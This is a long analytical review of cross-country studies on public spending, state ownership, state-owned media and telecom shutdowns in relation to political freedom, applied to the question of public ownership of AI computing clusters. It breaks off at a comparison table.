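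Public spending can protect liberties directly by funding courts, public defenders and election officials. *Government spending, rights, and civil liberties* (de Mello and Sab, 2002) found that, in a sample of industrial and developing countries, higher spending on law and order seemed to improve indicators of rights, while corruption was associated with worse scores. However, the indicators were property rights, equality before the law and economic freedom, and only equality before the law is close to civil liberties in the sense used here. Spending on law and order also funds police, who can protect people's rights or violate them.

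### Whether freedom leads to spending

Political freedom may also lead to larger public budgets. In a democracy, people with below-average incomes usually outnumber the rich and can vote for pensions and health care, whereas an autocrat can ignore them. If freedom does lead to larger budgets, the correlation between the two does not show whether spending is safe.

Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2003), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared public policies across 142 countries using averages for 1960–90. They measured democracy by a 0-to-1 index of how far countries chose their leaders through competitive elections. After controlling for GDP per head, population, the share of people over 65, British legal origins and communist rule, they found that democracy made no statistically significant difference to government consumption, education spending,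 pensions or other social spending. Democracies collected almost 4 percentage points of GDP less in revenue than comparable non-democracies.

These results weaken the simple explanation that free countries vote for bigger states. The age of the population may explain more of the difference in spending. Mulligan and colleagues found that countries with more old people spent more on pensions and other social programmes, and many of those countries are established democracies. Dolan controlled for income but not for age, so age could account for part of the association he found.

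Mulligan and colleagues examined changes of regime in Spain, Portugal, Greece and Chile, using Italy, which was democratic throughout, as a neighbour for comparison. They found little change in economic and social policy that they could attribute to the change of regime. This suggests a different reading of James's observation about southern Europe. Spain's budget grew from 18.8 per cent of GDP in 1960 to 32.2 per cent in 1980, but Italy's rose from 30.1 to 42.1 per cent over the same period without a change of regime.

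Mulligan and colleagues found that full democracies spent 3.44 percentage points of GDP less on the military than full autocracies, other things equal. Democracies were also less likely to keep the death penalty and to regulate religion, and their police were less likely to practise torture widely. Mulligan and colleagues attribute these differences to competition for office. They argue that a dictator has much the same reasons as an elected leader to build schools, but a stronger reason to spend money on keeping rivals out of office. A study of developing countries by ODI, a London research institute, also found that democratic governments appeared to spend less on security and defence. Unlike Mulligan and colleagues, it found that they spent more on education.

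Habibi's result on defence therefore probably arises at least partly because repression leads to higher spending. A ruler who intends to stay in power illegitimately will want a larger army because it can help them do so.

An older study, *Civil Liberty* (Bilson, 1982), also pointed to political competition. It used data on 184 states in 1979 to compare two explanations of repression. On Hayek's view, repression follows from the loss of economic freedom. On the other, a ruling party acts like a monopolist and represses its rivals to protect its position. The evidence fitted the monopoly explanation better, as countries dominated by one or a few parties tended to have less civil liberty. Liberty was also greater where incomes were higher and where wages made up more of total income.

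If this explanation is right, rulers who fear their opponents also have a reason to buy computing clusters for surveillance. Repression and public ownership of compute could then rise together even if the ownership did not cause the repression.

Most of these studies are also limited because they compare different countries with each other. A panel study follows many countries over time and can compare each with its own past, so stable national traits such as religion or legal tradition cannot produce the result. In research on economic growth, Bergh reports that countries with large governments do not seem to do worse, but that rich countries whose governments expanded tended to grow more slowly. Comparisons between countries could similarly miss harm to liberty caused by rising spending.

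### Large budgets and central planning

Bergh offers an explanation of why some large governments have avoided Hayek's road to serfdom. He separates the money a programme needs from the knowledge officials need to run it well. Hayek objected to planning largely because information about what people want and can do is scattered among them and keeps changing. A programme can be expensive without requiring officials to collect much of this information.

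Unemployment insurance costs a great deal but pays out by rule when people lose their jobs, whereas a scheme that gives seed capital to start-ups costs little but requires officials to guess which firms will succeed. Bergh's "Hayekian welfare state" is an ideal type in which the state spends heavily, mostly on rule-based programmes such as unemployment insurance, follows the rule of law, and corrects its mistakes.

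His main example is the Swedish pension system. Under the old system, the state promised certain benefits and assumed a single retirement age. Officials therefore had to forecast births, productivity and employment, and know what pensions people would want. In 1994 parliament agreed on a system that links pensions to contributions and adjusts them for remaining life expectancy. People could choose to retire at any age from 61, and could combine work with a partial pension. The state still handled huge sums, but it left many more decisions to individuals.

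Bergh writes about prosperity, but his distinction also matters for liberty. A programme that requires officials to judge individual cases gives them much more chance to favour friends and punish critics than a pension paid by formula does.

A public data centre is usually closer to the seed-capital scheme. It costs little compared with a national pension system, but somebody has to decide which projects get scarce computing time. A panel that ranks proposals by their value to the nation faces Hayek's knowledge problem on a small scale, and can turn down projects for political reasons. The state could reduce both problems by selling time at a published price, or by giving every qualified researcher the same allowance and letting them trade it. Officials would then make far fewer decisions about individual users, even with the same owner and budget.

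Bergh's distinction does not cover the danger of surveillance. A ministry can search private messages without knowing what citizens want from computing, so its cluster can look harmless by the knowledge test and still seriously threaten privacy.

Bergh also warns against copying Sweden. Its reforms required a state able to carry out ambitious policies, and that ability seems to depend on citizens' trust in one another. Building a large welfare state without that ability and trust may be dangerous. For the same reason, Sweden's record offers little reassurance when a government with weak courts proposes to buy a national cluster.

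### Why spending is a poor measure of ownership

A government could take over a strategic industry with little effect on public spending as a share of GDP. The $7 billion of hardware in xAI's Colossus cluster equals roughly 0.02 per cent of annual US GDP. If the US government had bought it at that price, Dolan's first estimate would imply a gain in personal freedom of about 0.0006 points on a ten-point scale. That figure is meaningless because the regression has no data on who owns computers, but any inference about publicly owned compute from total public spending relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

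Some acquisitions would not appear in the figures. National accounts usually treat a government's purchase of company shares as an exchange of one asset for another, not as spending. Large state-owned companies that sell to the public also mostly fall outside the standard measure. James shows that this exclusion can leave out a lot of public investment. Australia ranked only 18th of 24 rich countries in general government spending, yet in 1975–79 its public enterprises carried out 18.7 per cent of the country's investment in fixed assets, the third-highest share among 16 countries.

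The error can go the other way too, since vouchers for commercial cloud services raise public spending without adding to what the state owns.

In Dolan's data, governments that accounted for a larger share of their country's investment tended to spend less on public consumption and transfers, and to set lower top tax rates. High public spending is therefore not a reliable sign of extensive state ownership. Russia and China were both close to the median in public spending, in the same range as the United States.

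## Comparisons of countries by state ownership and economic freedom

Several researchers have measured markets and ownership directly instead of relying on public budgets. They test the Hayek–Friedman hypothesis, the claim that political freedom cannot last without economic freedom or private ownership. Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024) distinguish these two conditions in *You have nothing to lose but your chains?* They read Friedman as saying that political freedom needs economic freedom, and Hayek as saying that it needs private ownership of the means of production, such as firms, land and machines. A country with high tariffs and strict price controls has little economic freedom, yet all its firms may be private. A doctoral dissertation from Middle Tennessee State University, *Essays in Political Economy and the History of Economic Thought*, supports this reading of Hayek.

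Hayek's condition is more relevant to publicly owned compute, but most of the tests concern economic freedom because think tanks publish scores for it every year.

### Tests based on economic freedom

Burkhart (2000), in *Economic Freedom and Democracy*, added Freedom House's economic freedom rankings of 82 countries in 1995 to a statistical model of what makes countries democratic. The rankings covered people's freedom to own property, earn a living, run a business, invest their earnings, trade internationally and take part in the market. Burkhart concluded that democracy does not require unrestricted capitalism and does best where government concern for social welfare balances it. This conclusion fits the findings on public spending and, like them, does not settle Hayek's claim about ownership.

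In *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom*, Lawson and Clark (2010) studied up to 123 countries since 1970 and found relatively few exceptions to the hypothesis, meaning countries that combined fairly high political freedom with fairly low economic freedom. The exceptions became rarer over time. Such combinations may be unstable, but governments in much of the world also cut tariffs and sold state firms in the 1980s and 1990s, which would have made low economic freedom rarer in any case.

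The economist Frederic Pryor was more sceptical in *Capitalism and freedom?* (2010). He scored how capitalist countries were around 2000 by combining measures of private ownership, its legal protection, competition and economic freedom. He found a high correlation between these scores and political freedom. His data appendix, *Measures of Capitalism and Political Freedom*, lists 90 countries. Both scales have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

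| Country | Capitalism | Political freedom |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.12 | 1.10 |
| Singapore | 1.97 | −1.04 |
| Botswana | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Norway | 0.41 | 1.17 |
| Slovenia | −0.64 | 0.91 |
| Russia | −1.13 | −0.76 |
| China | −1.63 | −2.34 |
| Syria | −2.92 | −2.52 |

Whether these data support the hypothesis depends on the definition of low capitalism. Eleven countries score more than one standard deviation below the average on capitalism, and none of them has above-average political freedom. But of the 47 countries that score anywhere below the average, 16 are politically freer than average, including Slovenia, Poland and Mauritius.

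Pryor then looked at changes during the nineteenth century and concluded that they refuted Friedman's conjecture. He reconciled the two results by showing that capitalism and political freedom are both related to possible confounders, such as the population's level of education.

The nineteenth-century result is weaker evidence against Hayek than against the idea that more capitalism brings more freedom, because most economies of the period were already largely privately owned. If private ownership is only a minimum requirement for political freedom, countries that met it could gain or lose freedom without any change in capitalism, which is consistent with Hayek's claim.

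*The Hayek–Friedman hypothesis on the press* (Bjørnskov, 2017) tracks countries annually from 1993 to 2011, using Freedom House's press freedom scores and the economic freedom index of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Press freedom tended to improve after economic freedom did. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison at one date, although the two indices overlap somewhat because Freedom House's press scores also cover economic pressures on the media.

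The association came mainly from changes in market openness, which is separate from ownership. For compute, openness would mostly mean being able to rent machines abroad, which a government can allow or forbid regardless of who owns the machines at home.

Murphy and O'Reilly (2026), in *Sequencing institutional development*, found a less favourable result for democracy as a whole. They used data on 99 countries from 1975 to 2020 to test for Granger causality. One variable Granger-causes another if adding its past values improves predictions based on the other's own past. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, Granger-caused economic freedom, but neither Granger-caused democracy.

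Researchers disagree partly because they test different claims. Kapás and Czeglédi, in *Political and Economic Freedom, and the Social Orders*, distinguish three: that economic freedom brings about political freedom, that a country needs economic freedom to become politically free, and that a politically free country needs it to stay free. They defend only the third, and only for societies in which people can set up companies and parties without the favour of a ruling elite. They examined how long different combinations of the two freedoms lasted in 130 countries between 1970 and 2005, and the results supported the third claim. It is also the most relevant one for an established democracy considering public ownership of compute.

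### What economic freedom scores measure

Several of these studies use *Economic Freedom of the World*, an index that Lawson helps compile for the Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank. The index averages five parts. Four give higher scores for limited government, meaning low taxes and spending, sound money, free trade and light regulation. The fifth scores the legal system and the protection of property.

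Cohen (2010), in *Is "economic freedom" strictly free market capitalism?*, argues that the index therefore mixes free markets with good governance. He used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind the correlations among many measures. His data were countries' average 1995–2006 scores on the five parts of the index and on three outside measures of governance. He left out the outside measures of corruption and the rule of law because they overlapped so much with the index's legal part that including them would have favoured his conclusion.

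Cohen found two main underlying factors. One was closely tied to both governance and the legal part of the index. The other reflected free markets, accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation, and had little to do with the legal part. He then tested a model, specified in advance, in which the legal part could depend on both free markets and governance. The legal part's link with free markets was not statistically significant, and the model fitted better without it. Free markets and good governance were still strongly related.

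Independent courts make the correlation between economic and political freedom harder to interpret. They raise a country's economic freedom score and also protect journalists and opposition parties, so a country could do well on both measures because of its courts, regardless of who owns its industry.

Friedman's defenders can fairly reply that the legal part belongs in the index because private property means little without courts to protect it. But then the tests are evidence for the value of honest courts at least as much as for private ownership, and a government can buy a data centre without weakening its courts. Cohen's comparison of 21 rich countries also shows that good governance does not require a minimal state. Most of northern continental Europe had larger governments and more regulation than the English-speaking countries and Switzerland, but was governed about as well.

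### How to test for a necessary condition

Hayek claimed that private ownership is necessary for political freedom. Only a politically free country with extensive state ownership would contradict this claim, so testing it means looking for such a country. A regression instead estimates how much political freedom changes, on average, as state ownership changes, and every country in the sample influences the result. Singapore, which is very capitalist but has little political freedom, weakens the link between capitalism and freedom in a regression. It does not contradict Hayek, because he did not think private ownership was enough by itself to make a country free.

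A researcher testing for a necessary condition therefore looks for such countries. Finding none does not refute the hypothesis, even if the average relationship among the other countries is weak. But only countries with extensive state ownership can provide evidence, and there have been relatively few of them. One wrong score can also create or hide a violation, whereas it would hardly change a regression on thousands of observations.

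### The search for violations

Benzecry and colleagues ran this test on Hayek's version of the hypothesis. They measured ownership with V-Dem's expert score and freedom with V-Dem's index of political civil liberties, which covers expression and association but not the right to own property.

Benzecry and colleagues counted a country as violating Hayek's hypothesis in a given year if its scores showed heavy to complete state ownership and high political civil liberties. Because Hayek claimed that freedom could not persist under state ownership, they separated continuous violations from temporary ones. They found no continuous violations under the strict definition, but there were temporary ones, such as those in Belarus and Ukraine during their transitions.

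In an earlier version of the study, which used annual data going back to 1789, Reinarts, Benzecry and Smith (2023) reported only one robust violation of Hayek's claim, Belarus in 1991. When they loosened the definition to include mixed economies with moderate to heavy state ownership, they found a few robust violations, but the great majority of cases still fitted the claim.

Belarus is the most instructive case because state ownership came first and political freedom then disappeared, as Hayek would have predicted. When its Communist Party lost power in 1991, the state still owned almost the whole economy. Alyaksandr Lukashenka won the presidency in 1994 and soon took over the other branches of government. New Eastern Europe (2025), a magazine on the region's politics, reports that he rejected privatisation and that state-owned enterprises produce around 55 per cent of GDP by various estimates.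 Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) gives Belarus 7 out of 100.

Ukraine's violation, by contrast, ended because its governments sold much of the state's property in the 1990s. It therefore cannot show what would have happened to political freedom if the state had kept its firms. The same is true of Czechoslovakia, which held free elections in June 1990, while the state still owned nearly all industry, and began large-scale privatisation only afterwards. A short violation supports Hayek if it ended because state ownership destroyed freedom, but not if it ended because free voters chose governments that sold the firms.

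In *Socialism*, the same three researchers later compared the ownership score with V-Dem's Academic Freedom Index, which runs from 0 to 1 (Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith, 2025). Their data covered 180 countries between 1900 and 2022. No country under state socialism scored above 0.7 on the index in any year. The index's components are each scored from 0 to 4, and no such country scored above 3 for either the freedom to research and teach or universities' control over their own affairs.

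Scholars' freedom to exchange and publish ideas produced more exceptions. Five countries scored above 3 under state socialism: Bosnia and Herzegovina in 1992–95, Botswana in 1964–65, Guinea-Bissau in 1984–85, Russia in 1990–91 and Zambia in 1980–90. Few are convincing examples of freedom under state ownership. Bosnia was at war, Botswana was still a British protectorate, and Zambia allowed only one party for nearly the whole period.

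Botswana also appears in 1993–95, this time with a high score for the absence of surveillance and intimidation on campus. By then it had held competitive elections for almost three decades. If the state owned most of the economy, Botswana looks like the lasting exception that Hayek thought impossible. But Pryor's data put it well above average on capitalism around 2000, so V-Dem's experts may have overstated the state's share. The number of violations depends on how accurately a handful of experts judged ownership in a few small countries.

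### How much the absence of violations proves

An invented example shows the limits of this kind of test. Suppose a researcher classifies 150 regimes, each of which lasted ten years.

| Ownership of the economy | Politically free | Not free |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly private | 60 | 80 |
| Mostly state | 0 | 10 |

The ten regimes with mostly state ownership provide 100 country-years without a violation. If violations occur at a rate p and each year is independent, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

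p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The years are not independent, because a government that bans opposition newspapers one year usually bans them the next. Counting every year separately gives n = 100 and an upper bound of about 3 per cent, which would suggest that freedom almost never survives state ownership. If each regime counts once, n is 10 and the bound rises to about 26 per cent, so the same history is compatible with as many as one in four such regimes staying free.

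Ten independent regimes would still be good evidence of an association between state ownership and lack of freedom. Of the 140 regimes with privately owned economies, 80 are not free. If ownership made no difference, the chance that all ten regimes with state-owned economies would be unfree is about (80/140)¹⁰, or 0.4 per cent. The researcher could reasonably conclude that regimes with state-owned economies are less often free, but not that they can never be free.

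Real regimes may provide even less evidence than the ten invented ones. After 1945 the Soviet Union imposed or sustained similar governments in Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria. If one foreign power had installed six of the ten invented regimes, there would be only about five independent cases. The upper bound would then be 45 per cent, and even if ownership made no difference, there would be a 6 per cent chance of finding no free regime. Data going back to 1789 add little, because few governments owned most of their economies before the Russian Revolution of 1917.

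### State ownership and one-party rule

Near-total state ownership has mostly come with one-party rule. Communist parties took over firms, banned rival parties and censored newspapers as part of the same programme, so party rule probably confounds these comparisons.

Countries where state ownership and one-party rule ended at different times help to show how each affects political freedom. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes how China and Vietnam dismantled much of their socialist economies while keeping Leninist dictatorship. Political freedom remained very limited even as private business grew. In Czechoslovakia, the Communist Party lost its monopoly on power before the state sold its firms, and political freedom followed almost at once. In all three countries, political freedom depended more on party rule than on ownership.

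Hayek's defenders can argue that private ownership was never supposed to guarantee freedom, so China and Vietnam do not contradict him, and that Czechoslovakia's state-owned democracy was too brief to show that the combination could last. They can also argue that state ownership reduces freedom partly by leading to one-party rule, in which case treating one-party rule as a separate cause would hide the effect. Zambia offers some support for this argument, because its government took majority stakes in the copper mines from 1970 and banned other parties in 1972. However, the same president did both, and he may have wanted control of the mines and of politics for the same reason.

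A country's political system may also affect how much its state owns. Aldashev, Rantakari and Zanarone (2024) built a theoretical model in which firms need to motivate their employees and a ruler may seize what the firms produce. A ruler who owns a firm pays no tax on it, so she has a stronger incentive than a private owner to hire people for tasks that a contract can specify. But she cannot credibly promise employees a share of the output, because she could take it back. Private owners can make that promise in a democracy, where seizure is limited, so private firms do better there. In an autocracy nobody can make it credibly, so state ownership has the advantage. If the model is right, autocracies will tend to own more firms even if ownership has no effect on freedom.

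This evidence does not show that near-total state ownership is safe. To separate its effects from those of one-party rule, researchers would need a competitive democracy whose state owned nearly everything for several decades. Hayek would say that such a country cannot exist, but the lack of examples may also be because voters have rarely wanted one.

### Experts who score both variables

V-Dem relies on about 3,500 country experts, according to *Which Institutions Rule?* (Boese and Eberhardt, 2022). An expert who thinks of Belarus as a Soviet-style dictatorship may let that impression influence both scores. V-Dem corrects for harsh graders, but this correction cannot easily detect an impression that most experts on a country share. Because direct control counts as ownership, a dictator who gives orders to private firms can also make a country's economy look more state-owned than it is.

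Pryor's appendix includes the private share of total investment, a measure of ownership that depends less on opinion. Its correlation with his combined measure of courts and law is only 0.31. The separate scores for judicial independence, impartial courts and the rule of law, which draw heavily on opinion surveys and expert ratings, correlate with each other at about 0.9. Some of this difference is expected because those scores partly describe the same thing. Still, the weak correlation with investment suggests that ownership is less closely tied to other institutions than expert ratings might imply. The investment share is also flawed because it measures what the state is building now, not what it already owns.

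Some evidence suggests that V-Dem's experts can judge state ownership and freedom separately. Who owns a country's factories is easier to observe than how freely its people speak, and the experts scored Belarus in 1991 as both state-owned and free. Shared impressions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the Soviet Union and Maoist China clearly combined state ownership with repression. Such impressions matter much more in borderline cases, which determine whether the pattern has any exceptions.

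### From a whole economy to one industry

Even if Hayek's claim were proven for whole economies, it would be only weak evidence about a single industry. The tests compare countries where the state owns most of the economy with countries where it does not, and public ownership of compute alone would not move a country from one group to the other.

Rich democracies have owned large industries for long periods. Kenworthy's *The Good Society* describes a general trend towards more public ownership until about 1980, when the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia began to sell public enterprises aggressively. By then, Britain's government had owned the coal mines and railways for three decades, and the country still had competitive elections and a free press. Norway's state owns about two-thirds of Equinor, the country's main oil company, and Norway scores near the top of Pryor's list for political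 freedom. So a country can stay free while its state owns a strategic industry for decades, at least where most other firms are private and the courts work.

Coal and oil are imperfect comparisons, however, because a computing cluster, unlike a mine, can be used by a government for surveillance. A danger specific to computing could not show up in national scores, because almost all the data come from periods when no industry had comparable uses.

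Evidence on state ownership across whole economies would apply more directly to compute if most other activities came to depend on it. The share of national wealth invested in data centres would then understate the power a state gained by owning them, and a better measure would be the number of firms, newspapers and campaigns that could not function without access to them.

According to *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, business owners seldom oppose those in power where the state owns a great deal and offers most of the opportunities. R Street feared the same dependence among AI firms. The essay also reports a very strong correlation between state control of the economy and regime type. That correlation has the problems already described, but dependence on the state could still discourage opposition within one industry if developers could rent a frontier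 cluster only from the government.

Private concentration can also damage democracy, and tests for violations of Hayek's hypothesis are not designed to detect this damage. Western democracies have kept most of their capital privately owned, so they meet his condition even when their political freedom declines. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (2025), a discussion paper from the IZA labour economics institute, reports a strong correlation in the West over the past quarter-century between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and the erosion of democracy. This is also only a correlation, and other changes, such as the spread of social media, could have contributed to all three. Even so, a country cannot assume that private ownership of its compute will keep its freedoms safe.

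## Studies of state-owned media and telecommunications

Newspapers, television stations and telephone networks resemble compute more closely than mines or oil fields do, because their owners can decide what people read, monitor whom they contact or cut off their access. Researchers have also recorded who owns each firm in these industries, so studies of them rely less on experts' impressions of a whole economy.

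### State ownership of newspapers and television

*Who Owns the Media?* (Djankov, McLiesh and colleagues, 2003) identified the owners of the five largest daily newspapers and five largest television stations in each of 97 countries as of December 1999. It traced chains of shareholdings to the owner with the most votes, as long as that owner had at least 20 per cent at every link. On average, the state controlled 29 per cent of a country's leading newspapers and 60 per cent of its leading television stations.

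They used these data to compare two theories. Under the public interest theory, governments own media because news is expensive to gather but cheap to pass on, and because rich proprietors may slant it. If so, countries with more state-owned media should be freer. Under the public choice theory, politicians own media to help themselves stay in power, so those countries should be less free.

The regressions controlled for income per head, primary school enrolment, the degree of autocracy and the general extent of state-owned enterprise. The table gives the estimated difference between a country where the state owns all the leading outlets and one where it owns none. Each outcome runs from 0 to 1.

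| Outcome | All newspapers state-owned | All television state-owned |
|---|---|---|
| Political rights | −0.18 | −0.12 (weak evidence) |
| Civil liberties | −0.15 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Journalists jailed, 1997–99 | +0.45 | +0.41 |

The civil liberties score is a rescaled version of Freedom House's seven-point rating. A difference of 0.15 equals a little less than one point on the original scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a quarter of a point to one and a half points. The estimate was slightly larger when Djankov and colleagues left out the rich OECD countries. A second count of jailed journalists, from Reporters sans Frontières, was not significantly associated with ownership.

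General state ownership had almost no association with civil liberties in the same regression. This suggests that which industries a state owns matters more than how many. If so, the studies of whole economies could miss a danger specific to industries that carry information. But the estimate is imprecise, and controlling for autocracy may hide part of the effect, as controlling for one-party rule could.

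The comparison covers a single year, and Djankov and colleagues accept that it cannot establish causation. Causation may run the other way, since in their data the state's share of the press was about 67 percentage points higher at the autocratic end of their scale than at the democratic end, other things equal. Freedom House also counts free expression as a civil liberty, so a country can lose points directly because its government runs all the newspapers.

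Deciding what counted as state ownership caused further problems. One company published all five of Singapore's leading newspapers. Djankov and colleagues classed it as private because a family controlled 47 per cent of the votes, although the government had to approve the owners of special shares that carried 200 votes each. Cases like this probably understate the association between state *control* and repression. However, Djankov and colleagues classed outlets belonging to a ruler's close relatives as state-owned only in single-party states. This rule exaggerates the correlation between state ownership and the political system, because it makes the measure of ownership depend partly on the political system.

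### Why television shows a weaker association

In Western Europe, the state owned more than half of the television market, measured by viewing, but none of the leading newspapers. The BBC, whose charter protects it from government interference, counts as state-owned, and so does a station that Myanmar's military controls directly. Grouping such different broadcasters would weaken any association between state television and repression.

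Djankov and colleagues suggest another explanation, that private newspapers can expose what state television leaves out. They found worse outcomes where the state owned both than where it owned only one. This fits a reading of Friedman in which a dissenter mainly needs someone else to ask. However, when they grouped countries by the state's share of the press, they found no clear sign that only a monopoly does harm.

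The sample also contained almost no private monopolies, so it cannot show whether a private monopoly would be better than a public one. That is a serious gap for compute, because a few private firms own most of it.

Election coverage in Ukraine shows how control can extend beyond ownership. Monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe measured the share of each station's first-round coverage that went to the incumbent and how much of it was favourable.

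| Station | Owner | Coverage given to the incumbent | Favourable part of that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UT1 | The state | 51% | 75% |
| Inter | Private, with a senior parliamentary official among three shareholders | 48.5% | 73% |
| 1+1 | Private majority; a state company held 49% without votes | 34% | 50% |
| STB | Private | 23% | 40% |

Inter was private but favoured the incumbent almost as much as the state channel did, while 1+1 was more balanced despite the state's large stake. Four stations in one campaign are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a government's informal ties to an AI company could matter more than shares it cannot vote.

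### Why governments buy control of information

The economist John Lott had already studied causation in the other direction. *Public Schooling, Indoctrination, and Totalitarianism* (Lott, 1999) compared countries over time and found that more totalitarian governments, and those that transferred more wealth between citizens, invested more in information they controlled, through public schools and state-owned media. Public spending on education varied in much the same way as state ownership of television stations.

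Lott concluded that these results contradict the usual view that governments fund education as a public good that supports democracy. He found the same pattern when he examined the fall of communism separately.

If he is right, some of the association that Djankov and colleagues found exists because repressive governments want to own television stations. But spending on schools is a poor measure of indoctrination, since a government may spend more because it has more children to teach. The fall of communism is also hard to use as a test, because parties, budgets and property rights changed together.

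If Bilson's findings on repression also apply to compute, a government's reasons for buying a cluster would matter more than the purchase itself. Citizens whose government already censors the press would have reason to worry even if it only rented the machines.

### Internet shutdowns at African elections

Owners of telecom networks can stop people from communicating with each other, whereas television owners choose what viewers see. *Blocking the Bottleneck* (Freyburg and Garbe, 2018) examines whether state ownership makes it easier to cut off communication, using 33 national elections held in sub-Saharan Africa between 2014 and 2016. It defines a shutdown as any deliberate and considerable disruption of internet access, including blocking services such as WhatsApp and slowing connections. By this definition, governments shut down the internet during ten of the elections.

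Freyburg and Garbe sorted the elections by whether the state owned a majority of at least one internet service provider, whether the country was an autocracy, and whether people outside the government committed election violence. They looked for combinations of these conditions that always went with a shutdown and found two. Every autocracy with a state-majority provider had a shutdown, and so did every country with election violence but no such provider.

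A simple count by ownership and political system gives less support to the importance of ownership.

| Elections with a shutdown | State-majority provider | No state-majority provider |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Democracies | 0 of 14 | 1 of 8 |
| All countries | 6 of 20 | 4 of 13 |

Shutdowns were about equally common with and without a state-majority provider. The political system made a much larger difference, with shutdowns at 9 of 11 elections in autocracies and 1 of 22 in democracies. The one democratic case, Gabon, is doubtful because other measures rate it as an autocracy.

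Among autocracies, the difference is in the direction that Freyburg and Garbe expected, but it depends on two elections out of eleven, the only ones without a shutdown. Both were among the five elections without a state-majority provider. If ownership made no difference, the chance of this result would be 18 per cent (10 of the 55 possible pairs).

Two of the six shutdowns in autocracies with state-majority providers are also uncertain. Ethiopia and Equatorial Guinea restricted the internet so often that Freyburg and Garbe found it hard to link the disruptions to the elections. Without those two shutdowns, the count would be 4 of 6, hardly different from 3 of 5.

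The measure of ownership is also crude. A country counts as having a majority state-owned provider even if that provider is one small company among many, and the data do not show which companies cut their customers off. A few countries appear twice, so the elections are not fully independent observations.

The 14 democratic elections are some evidence that a state can own a telecom company without shutting down the internet, but they cannot show that it never will. The rate of shutdowns could still be as high as about 19 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for state-owned economies and treating each election as independent. Later events are less reassuring about democracies in general. Senegal, long regarded as one of the region's more stable democracies, had five politically motivated shutdowns in three years, according to Polity's *Internet shutdowns are increasing dramatically in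 Africa* (2026).

### How ownership makes a shutdown easier

A government usually cannot cut internet access itself, so it has to ask providers to do it. A provider can turn off equipment, change the routing tables that direct data, or stop looking up addresses in a particular domain, such as Uganda's .ug. Each method depends on the company's staff complying with the request.

State ownership makes it easier for a government to get managers to agree to its requests. A government with a majority of the shareholder votes can appoint the directors, who choose the managers. It can therefore replace a manager who might refuse long before an election, when it doesn't yet need the manager's help.

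A private company may argue that the law or its operating licence does not allow the government's order. The government can threaten to revoke the licence, but a dispute takes time and may become public. A state-owned company is unlikely to start such a dispute with its own majority shareholder. Freyburg and Garbe consider legal threats unnecessary where the state already owns the infrastructure.

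A private company may have foreign shareholders who face pressure at home, but if the state is the only large shareholder, nobody with much influence over the company has to answer to a foreign public. Vodafone, a British company, publishes reports on the government requests it receives. In 2015 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and other experts declared that international human rights law does not permit internet "kill switches", even during conflict.

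When private companies rely on a state-owned competitor's network, the state may be able to disrupt service to their customers without the companies' consent. In Cameroon, for example, the state provider CamTel runs crucial parts of the national fibre network that other providers use.

However, none of these steps requires majority ownership. Governments often license companies only if they agree to suspend services on request, so a private company may have given up its best legal objection to a suspension before it starts operating.

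### Private companies that obeyed

During the Republic of Congo's 2016 presidential election, the interior minister told providers to shut down for reasons of "security and national safety". All three licensed providers complied, although they were private and the government did not own a majority of any of them. One belonged to a large Indian company, one to a large South African company, and one to a Congolese investor from a family reportedly close to the president.

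Uganda's government ordered providers to block Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp on polling day in 2016. The major providers complied, including companies with South African and Indian shareholders. Vodafone Uganda, whose main owners were based in Britain and the Netherlands, stayed connected. Freyburg and Garbe suggest that companies from established democracies may be more likely to resist such orders because they face legal and public pressure at home.

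Uganda also shows how hard it can be to classify ownership. A company run by the Libyan government owned 69 per cent of UTL, one of the companies that complied, and the Ugandan government owned the other 31 per cent, so neither private investors nor Uganda's own government held a majority. UTL served much of the population, and the Ugandan government later announced that it would take the company over.

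Western owners have often obeyed government orders too. During the protests against Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak in January 2011, the government had internet access cut off across almost the whole country. Vodafone suspended mobile services in some areas and said that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. State-controlled Telecom Egypt held a large minority stake in Vodafone's Egyptian business, but the order also applied to the other mobile companies.

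Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and ordered companies to block social media and then mobile data. Telenor, a Norwegian company with a large network there, objected publicly but complied, and left the country the following year. Telenor competed with Myanmar's state-owned operator, but it was also majority state-owned, by Norway, a democracy.

These cases show that a government does not need to own a company to shut it down. But they cannot be used to estimate how often private companies refuse, because a government that expects a refusal may never give the order. Looking only at shutdowns therefore makes private companies seem more obedient than they are. It also misses cases in which ownership made an order unnecessary because the managers already knew what the government wanted.

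### Ownership data for individual companies

A better test would compare providers in the same country when the government orders them to block access. *The political power of internet business* (Freyburg, Garbe and Wavre, 2022) presents a dataset that makes such comparisons easier. The Telecommunications Ownership and Control (TOSCO) dataset covers 49 African countries from 2000 to 2019. It records who owns each provider and how much they hold, not just whether the provider is public or private, so researchers can distinguish a British shareholder from a Libyan state company.

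The regressions in *The political power of internet business* use data from earlier research on whether the internet spreads democracy and reduces corruption. They do not test whether state-owned companies comply more readily with shutdown orders.

WZB's follow-up, *The Elite Networks Project*, addresses that question by combining TOSCO with data on the use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which let people reach blocked sites through a computer elsewhere. The researchers use these data to work out which companies blocked or censored access between 2017 and 2021. They ask whether owners' ties to governments, at home and abroad, make companies more willing to comply even when doing so loses them money.

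Comparing companies within one country gives much better evidence about ownership than comparing countries, because the companies face the same government, laws and protests. For example, a state-owned company might block access while its private competitor stays online. VPN use is an indirect measure, though. People without an internet connection can't use a VPN, so the method should detect blocked websites better than complete blackouts.

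### How far compute resembles a telecom network

Whether any of this carries over to compute depends on what the state wants to do with it.

| Feature | Telecom network | Frontier training cluster |
|---|---|---|
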